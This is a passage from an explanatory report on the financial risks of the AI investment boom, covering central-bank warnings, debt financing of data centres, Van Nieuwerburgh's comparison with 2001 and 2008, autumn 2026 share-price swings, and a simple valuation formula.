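Official warnings focus on how losses would spread. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which the Bank thinks makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to reach another. The Bank also thinks AI investment may be raising interest rates worldwide by increasing the demand for capital. Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, likewise reports that the boom is putting pressure on capital markets while lifting growth.

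In the same report, the Bank partly counters the case for a bubble by noting that AI investment has supported the world economy and that repeated swings in investors' expectations of AI profits have had limited effects on other markets. It also judges that the British financial system has been resilient. The Bank warns of vulnerability but does not estimate the probability of a crash.

The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said AI investment could cause trouble if markets overestimate the returns, if the profits arrive late, or if the public loses trust in AI, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

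In January, three economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, described a shift from paying for AI out of cash flow to borrowing (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026, *Financing the AI boom*). They were giving their own views, not the institution's, but the hyperscalers' accounts have since confirmed the shift. In March, the International Monetary Fund's magazine published a more open-ended article on whether AI investment is a short-lived bubble or a lasting productivity boom like that of the 1990s (IMF, 2026). It is an opinion article, so it should not count as an official warning.

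Van Nieuwerburgh does not call the buildout a bubble. In an interview that 许 translated, he asked whether a crash would resemble 2001, when shareholders lost heavily but banks survived, or 2008, when losses at banks cut off credit to the whole economy. By his preliminary count, arrangements like Meta's Hyperion project account for about $1.4 trillion of debt, and banks hold roughly half of it.

He sees one important difference from 2008. Investment vehicles then financed decades-long mortgages with loans of only weeks or months, and collapsed when lenders refused to renew those loans. Hyperion's bonds last about as long as the leases meant to repay them, so its lenders cannot suddenly demand their money back, though they could still lose some of it.

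### Share prices in autumn 2026

AI shares were volatile in the autumn. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 per cent in a day after its October results, and Chinese AI shares slumped. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suddenly resigned and then returned. According to the Chinese financial site 中财网, the Bank of England said that AI shares had fallen sharply but still looked expensive and depended heavily on future profits.

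Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Strong demand for them would show that investors still believe in AI, but not that they are right to. Companies prefer to sell shares when prices are high, so a large offering can be a sign of an expensive market.

Price moves like these are hard to interpret because several things change at once. Alphabet's investors learned from the same results that its cloud revenue had doubled and that its free cash flow had been negative for a second quarter. *Financed Like Utilities* (vedanjanam, 2026) describes a similar case on 5 June, when the Nasdaq share index fell 4.18 per cent. An unexpectedly strong jobs report had pushed up interest rates at about the same time that the chip designer Broadcom declined to raise its AI sales forecast, but many people took the fall as a verdict on AI.

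Interest rates alone can move share prices a great deal. A standard formula for the value of a company whose profits grow steadily is:

value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

If investors require an annual return of 8 per cent and expect profit to grow by 5 per cent a year, the shares are worth 33 times next year's profit. If they require 8.5 per cent, the shares are worth 29 times that profit, or 14 per cent less. Share prices could therefore fall by more than Alphabet's did even if investors' views on AI stayed the same.

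Prices can also stay too high for years. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, warned of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996. The Nasdaq almost quadrupled over the next three years or so, then fell below its 1996 level in 2002. The rise did not prove Greenspan wrong, but anyone who had expected a crash in 1997 would have been mistaken.

Falling share prices can slow the buildout, whatever their cause. Alphabet has been selling shares to help pay for data centres, and OpenAI relies on investors to cover its losses, so lower prices make further construction more expensive for both. Van Nieuwerburgh found that when the American stock market moved 10 per cent, the shares of listed data-centre landlords used to move about 5 per cent, and now move about 10 per cent. A general fall in the market could therefore make it harder for these landlords to raise money too, even while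 their buildings were full.
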